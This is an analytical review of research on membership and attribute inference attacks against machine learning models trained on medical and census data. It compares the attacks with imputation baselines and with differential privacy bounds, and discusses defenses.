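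A small generalization error therefore doesn't guarantee privacy. Experiments provide some evidence that honestly trained models can also leak without overfitting, which the proof doesn't establish. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that some training records remain vulnerable to membership inference even when the model doesn't overfit. In *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020) found another source of leakage in models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. These models often resisted changes to training images better than changes to new ones, and the researchers used the difference to infer membership with up to 90% accuracy on a set of face photographs.

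Overfitting is still a good predictor of average risk. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) links larger generalization gaps to more accurate membership attacks, which infer whether a record was in the training data, across different datasets, model designs and training algorithms. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) likewise reports that overfitting plays a key role in these attacks when the attacker knows only some of a record's attributes. These findings are compatible with leaks from models that don't overfit, because the generalization gap is an average over many records and can be small even when a few unusual records stand out. Attribute advantage is also an average, so a value near zero doesn't rule out serious exposure for a few people.

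Differential privacy limits the advantage whether or not the model overfits. Yeom and colleagues prove that if a training procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy, every membership attack on the resulting model has

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{membership}} \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1$$

The same limit applies to attribute advantage, because an attribute attack can be no better than the membership attack built from it. The limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1 and 0.65 at ε = 0.5. It reaches 1, the largest possible advantage, at ε ≈ 0.69, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond that point. Actual protection may extend further. In the 2014 tests, the gap between training and validation patients had already disappeared at ε = 1.

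### Why attributes can stay hidden when membership leaks

In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried and failed to reproduce the link between overfitting and attribute inference on classifiers. They used records of places people had visited, shopping records, and images reduced to 50 numbers each. Membership attacks worked on many of the models. But when the researchers used three of those attacks to infer missing attributes, the attribute advantage never exceeded 0.007, even for heavily overfitted models.

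Zhao and colleagues explain this by comparing the records that each attack has to tell apart. In an ordinary membership test, the records from outside the training data usually differ from the training records in many ways. An attribute attacker has to compare versions of the same record that differ only in the missing values. They call the ability to tell a training record from such a close neighbor *strong membership inference*. This is very hard when the model gives nearly the same output for both versions, even if its outputs for more distant records differ.

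To test the explanation, the researchers took training records, changed a chosen number of attributes, and measured how well membership attacks could tell the altered records from the originals. On the location data, which has 467 yes-or-no attributes, one attack had an AUC of about 0.7 when 10 attributes differed. With one to three differences, the AUC was close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The researchers also retrained the attacks on examples of close neighbors, but this didn't solve the problem.

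The attacks did better at *approximate* attribute inference, where the attacker only has to get close to the true values. For the location and shopping data, Zhao and colleagues hid 15 yes-or-no attributes and counted an attempt as a success if at most 7 were wrong. The best attack reached an advantage of 0.16. These attacks also weakened when the model overfit less. On one version of the shopping data, increasing the dataset from 20,000 to 200,000 records cut the generalization gap from 0.37 to 0.19, and the advantage for approximate inference fell from 0.118 to 0.026. The advantage for exact inference stayed at or below about 0.005 throughout.

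Approximate success is easy to achieve, however. Someone who guesses each of the 15 attributes by tossing a coin will get at most 7 wrong half the time. An advantage of 0.16 shows that the model leaks something about its training records, but the attacker may still know very little about any single attribute.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the difference between regression and classification. When the target is a regression model, the attacker knows an exact outcome, such as a dose of 21 mg, and can check each candidate value against it. With a classifier, the known outcome is only a category, which many versions of the record may fit equally well. Zhao and colleagues note that Jayaraman and Evans had also measured low attribute advantages on classifiers in 2019.

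The number of hidden attributes also matters. In the main experiment on location and shopping data, the attacker had to get all 15 hidden attributes right, choosing among 32,768 combinations. The conversion from membership to attribute inference then guarantees an attribute advantage of only 1/32,768 of the membership advantage, so a result near zero does not contradict Yeom and colleagues' theorem. Zhao and colleagues also tried hiding a single attribute, which is a fairer comparison with the genotype attack, but the results were only slightly better.

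Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that no attribute attack can have a significant advantage unless strong membership inference is possible, but it fails if the attacker may decline to answer. For example, a population might consist of pairs of people whose records differ only in genotype. The training data contains one person from each of a few pairs, and the model's output reveals which pairs are represented but not which person is in the data. Strong membership inference is then impossible. But an attacker who guesses the genotype at random for people in those pairs, and gives no answer for the rest, will be correct for about half of the training records and almost none of the others, so the attribute advantage is nearly 0.5.

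The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that an attack performs about as well on a training record's close neighbor as on a fresh record from the population. In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, the models often behaved similarly on close neighbors and training records, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. In the imagined population, the attacker has learned which pairs are represented but nothing about anyone's genotype. The advantage would disappear if the attacker had to guess for everyone.

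Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that attribute inference is "infeasible" also depends on their measure. Like Yeom and colleagues' measure, it doesn't count an attack as successful if the attack works equally well on people outside the training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations in the population can be a privacy problem when the attacker doesn't already know them, but they leave that case out of their study.

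## Do the attacks reveal more than imputation would?

An attack that works equally well on people inside and outside the training data has an attribute advantage of zero, but the attacker may still learn something new from it. Jayaraman and Evans tested for this in 2022 by comparing attackers who can use a model with an attacker who has the same outside information but no model.

They built two datasets. Texas-100X contains 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and Census19 contains about 1.7 million records from a 2019 US census survey. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 50,000 records from each dataset. The Texas model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. It overfits, with 61% accuracy on training records and 46% on new ones. The census model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000, with 88% accuracy on training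 records and 86% on new ones.

The attackers have white-box access to the model, black-box access with confidence scores, or no access. Each also has 50, 500 or 5,000 complete records of people outside the training data, drawn either from the same population or from a skewed part of it, such as the seven busiest hospitals. The attacker without access trains a neural network on these records and uses it for imputation.

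### Accuracy against imputation

Jayaraman and Evans first gave every attacker plenty of outside data and measured accuracy:

| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Texas: gender | Texas: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues' membership-based attack | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' confidence-score attack | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
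| Highest confidence | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Highest confidence, weighted by imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The paper introduces the last two attacks. "Highest confidence" picks the attribute value that makes the model most confident in the person's true category. The weighted version first multiplies the confidence for each value by the probability that imputation assigns to that value.

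Outside the first column, none of the three unweighted attacks beats a constant guess. On race, which has seven values, two of them do worse than random guessing, which would be right 14% of the time. Only the weighted attack, which incorporates imputation, is consistently better than imputation alone, by 1 to 5 points.

On census gender, two of the unweighted attacks beat imputation by 4 points, although Jayaraman and Evans conclude that imputation outperforms these attacks. The results varied by less than 1 point between trials, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. It may arise because their formula for imputation uses only the person's other attributes, while the attacks also use the outcome, which here is income. If the experiments followed the formula, the attackers may have gained those 4 points from knowing that high earners are more often men. The weighted attack's small lead may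 have the same cause.

The comparison also covers only classifiers and leaves out the 2014 genotype attack, on the grounds that Mehnaz and colleagues' attack had outperformed it. The comparison is therefore indirect evidence about the warfarin result.

### Finding people with a rare value

Jayaraman and Evans argue that the people most at risk are usually those with a minority value, and that accuracy doesn't capture the harm of identifying even a few of them with confidence. They call this kind of attack *sensitive value inference*. In their test, the attacker ranks 10,000 people from the training data by how likely they are to have the sensitive value, and names the top 100. They measure the attack by its PPV, the share of those 100 who have the value. Naming people at random gives a PPV of 0.28 for Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas data and about 0.06 for Asian race in the census data.

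They also designed a white-box attack, which works on the Texas model as follows:

1. The attacker takes the outside records, sets ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them, and runs them through the network.
2. For each neuron, the attacker calculates the correlation between its activation and whether the person really is Hispanic.
3. The attacker keeps the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
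4. The attacker runs each target's record through the network, again with ethnicity set to "Hispanic", and scores the person by a weighted average of those ten activations.

The best neuron had a correlation of 0.39 with Hispanic ethnicity. Since every record in step 1 has the same ethnicity filled in, a neuron can correlate with the true value only through the other attributes. The network has learned combinations of those attributes that are associated with ethnicity, and the attacker uses them as an imputation model.

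The PPVs for Hispanic ethnicity were:

| Attack | 5,000 outside records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Black-box × imputation | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Black-box and imputation, combined by a decision tree | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| White-box × imputation | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| White-box and imputation, combined by a decision tree | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

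With 5,000 outside records, access to the model adds nothing measurable. The best combined attack scores 0.02 higher than imputation, which is less than the standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. With 500 records or fewer, imputation gets much worse but the white-box attack hardly changes, so access to the model makes up for the attacker's lack of data. Skewed data has a similar effect. With 5,000 records from 266 small hospitals, where fewer patients are Hispanic, imputation scored 0.44 and the white-box attack 0.49.

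The black-box attack alone is no better than chance. Combining it with imputation helped somewhat when outside data was scarce, but Jayaraman and Evans found that most such gains across all their settings were within the margin of error.

### Was the imputation good enough?

The white-box attack's lead over imputation depends on how well the imputation attacker uses a small dataset, and this attacker seems to have used it badly. For Asian race in the census data, imputation had a PPV of 0.91 with 5,000 records, 0.25 with 500, and 0.55 with 50. More data from the same population shouldn't make a sound method worse, but an attacker with 500 records could have more than doubled the PPV by using only 50 of them.

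The white-box attack scored 0.82 with 500 records, which was 0.57 higher than the imputation that Jayaraman and Evans ran, but only 0.27 higher than imputation with 50 records. A simpler statistical method, better suited to small samples, might narrow the gap further. The census records also include native country, so someone with no outside records could name 100 people born in Asian countries and would probably be right about most of them.

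In the Texas data, imputation from 50 records scored 0.24, below the 0.28 expected from random naming, so random naming is the fairer comparison. The white-box attack scored 0.47, still well above chance. The finding that a model can help an attacker who has little data therefore looks sound, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Learning about the population or about the records?

Jayaraman and Evans then asked whether the white-box attack exposes individual training records (dataset inference) or only patterns in the population (distribution inference). They looked for people whom imputation from 5,000 records would miss. On average, imputation gave 76 people a probability below 30% of being Hispanic but the white-box attack scored them above 0.90, and 39 of them were Hispanic.

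They removed those 39 records from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the attack. About 23 of the 39 people were still vulnerable, although the new model had not been trained on their records. Another 11 people became vulnerable who hadn't been before. Retraining a network shifts many scores slightly, and the 11 new cases suggest that this caused much of the change, so the 16 people who were no longer vulnerable are only weak evidence that the first model had memorized something about them. The PPV of the white-box attack with 500 outside records went from 0.52 to 0.54, well within the margin of error.

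Experiments with differential privacy gave similar evidence. The researchers retrained both models with privacy parameters ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On the Texas data, the white-box PPV stayed at 0.49 with 5,000 outside records and fell from 0.52 to 0.48 with 500. The attack on the private model scored 0.49 for people in the training data and 0.48 for people outside it. On the census data, private training slightly increased the PPV, and the ten chosen neurons became more strongly correlated with Asian race.

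This result differs from the warfarin tests only in how well the attack worked overall. In those tests, using private regressions at ε = 1 cut the attack's lead over a constant guess from 22 points to 5. In both studies, the attack on the private model did little or no better on training records than on others, and differential privacy limits only that difference.

The attackers also used different information. The warfarin attacker saw only predicted doses, so noise that spoiled the predictions also spoiled the attack. The private Texas model was also much less accurate than the original, at 30% instead of 46% on new patients, but this didn't weaken the attack on it. The white-box attacker doesn't need good predictions, and can use outside records to find whichever neurons still correlate with ethnicity.

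The two measures of leakage therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same private model. The white-box attack has an advantage of 0.01 by Yeom and colleagues' measure, but by Jayaraman and Evans's measure, with 50 outside records, it beats imputation by 0.22 and chance by 0.18.

### Is learning about a population a privacy harm?

Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, for the view that statistical inference isn't a privacy breach. They summarize his 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful", as arguing that such inference is just "science". This position is appealing in the warfarin case, because if merely publishing the link between genotype and dose counted as a privacy breach, much of medical research would too.

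This view permits an attack that Cormode (2011) demonstrated in *Personal privacy vs population privacy*, in which an attacker builds a classifier from data released under differential privacy and uses it to infer people's private attributes accurately. Jayaraman and Evans credit Cormode with the opposite view, that a population inference is a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate guess about an individual, even one who was never in the data.

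Their own answer depends on what the attacker could already know. If the population statistics are public, imputation works just as well and releasing the model adds no risk. If they aren't, and an attack on the model does better than imputation, releasing the model does add risk. In a summary of the work, *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, Jayaraman stresses that the distribution can itself be private.

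Comparing an attack with imputation is a good way to test whether the model helped the attacker, but it can't show whether that help was wrongful. Scientific research also tells people things they couldn't have inferred before, so useful findings would often fail the test too. A hospital that releases a model still has to weigh the value of what others learn from it against the harm they could do with it.

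The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. People can protect themselves from dataset inference by withholding their records, but this does nothing against distribution inference. The only remedies Jayaraman and Evans see for distribution inference are restricting access to the model or limiting what it discloses.

### Attacks on vulnerable groups

An attack with poor average accuracy may still work well on some people. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, developed a way to find these people with black-box access and no outside records. In the census data, the sensitive attribute was whether a person is married. The attacker queries the model twice for each person, once with "married" and once with "single", and plots the two confidence scores as a point. For each state, the attacker fits one line through the points of high earners and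 another through those of low earners. A wide angle between the lines suggests that marital status and income are strongly correlated in that state. The attacker then uses Mehnaz and colleagues' attacks only on people in the states with the widest angles.

Kabir and colleagues compared this with two kinds of imputation. "Ideal" imputation uses outside data that matches the training data, and "practical" imputation uses data from a somewhat different population. Both attackers choose their own target groups. The sensitive attribute was sex in the Texas data and marital status in Adult, an older census dataset. The table gives the better of the two model attacks:

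| Data and share of people targeted | Model attack | Ideal imputation | Practical imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, everyone | 63% | 65% | 63% |
| Census19, 5% | 74% | 67% | 64% |
| Texas-100X, everyone | 62% | 59% | 52% |
| Texas-100X, 1% | 100% | 78% | 43% |
| Adult, everyone | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Adult, 10% | 87% | 78% | 69% |

The census result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers selected the training records so that the correlation between marriage and income ranged from 0 in one state to 0.50 in another, with equal numbers of married and single people and equal numbers of high and low earners. In the state with a correlation of 0.50, someone who guessed marital status from income alone would be right 75% of the time, about as often as the attack (74%). "Ideal" imputation should have found the same rule in its matching data but reached only 67%, so it was a weak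 baseline.

The attack's perfect score on the Texas data covers 1% of patients. At 5%, its accuracy was 68%, below the 73% of ideal imputation. The attacker chose the 1% partly by admitting diagnosis, which can reveal a patient's sex by itself. Imputation scored 78% on a separately chosen group, and might have scored much higher on the attacker's 1%.

The Adult dataset provides the best evidence because the researchers didn't adjust its correlations. On this dataset, the targeted attack beat ideal imputation by 9 points when the attacker combined several attributes to choose the group, but the two tied at about 82% when the attacker used occupation alone.

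Kabir and colleagues argue that practical imputation is the right baseline, since real attackers rarely have perfectly matched data. In one test on the Adult dataset, 52% of the training records had a particular marital status, while only 10% or 20% of the attacker's outside records did. Imputation then did worse than the model attacks, however many outside records it used. But national marriage rates are public, and an attacker could use them to correct such a skewed sample.

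These results qualify the 2022 finding that black-box attacks rarely reveal more than imputation, because a black-box attacker may gain something by picking the right groups. Kabir and colleagues describe the attack as a form of distribution inference that exploits correlations within groups, so the results don't show that the model leaks individual training records.

### The risk to each record

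*Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) examines individuals rather than groups. Its tool for model owners, AttriVET, finds a person's neighbors, the training records with the same outcome and similar other attributes. It labels the person vulnerable if the person's sensitive value is more common among these neighbors than in the whole dataset. AttriVET never uses the model, yet its labels matched the success or failure of Mehnaz and colleagues' label-only attack for 98% to 99% of records across the three datasets. For the attack that uses confidence scores, the labels matched for 88% to 97% of records.

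This strongly supports the 2022 finding. When two values are equally common, as they were in the main Texas and census tests, AttriVET's rule in effect checks whether a majority vote among the neighbors would give the right answer. Such a vote is a simple form of imputation, so the label-only attack succeeds on almost exactly the people for whom imputation from the training records would succeed. An outside attacker doesn't have those records but can get the pattern from the model.

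An experiment on 100 people supports the same conclusion. For each person, Kabir and colleagues changed the neighboring records so that half were married and half single, and trained a new model. One attack then guessed marital status correctly for 51 of the 100 people and the other for 49, about as many as random guessing would. The sample is too small to rule out a slight leak from a person's own record, but the neighboring records clearly account for most of the risk.

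On the census data, Jayaraman and Evans's weighted attack was right slightly more often than imputation, 64.4% of the time against 64.1%. The label-only attack had a larger lead, at 69.8% against 65.8%. But the researchers had again fixed the correlation between marriage and income, this time at 0.4, so guessing from income alone would have been right 70% of the time.

Attackers can't run AttriVET, because it requires everyone's true sensitive values. Kabir and colleagues built a version for attackers that invents neighbors and measures the angle between confidence lines. On Adult, the attacks were right about 84% of the time for the quarter of people this version rated most vulnerable, compared with 70–71% for everyone. On the census data, the gain was only about 4 points.

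They also designed a defense that trains several models on balanced subsets of the data and combines them. It brought both of Mehnaz and colleagues' attacks below the imputation baseline on all three datasets. When the models voted on each prediction, the defense lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Training without the sensitive attribute lowered accuracy by only 1 to 4 points and would leave no missing field for these attacks to fill in, though Kabir and colleagues note that removing the attribute isn't always feasible.
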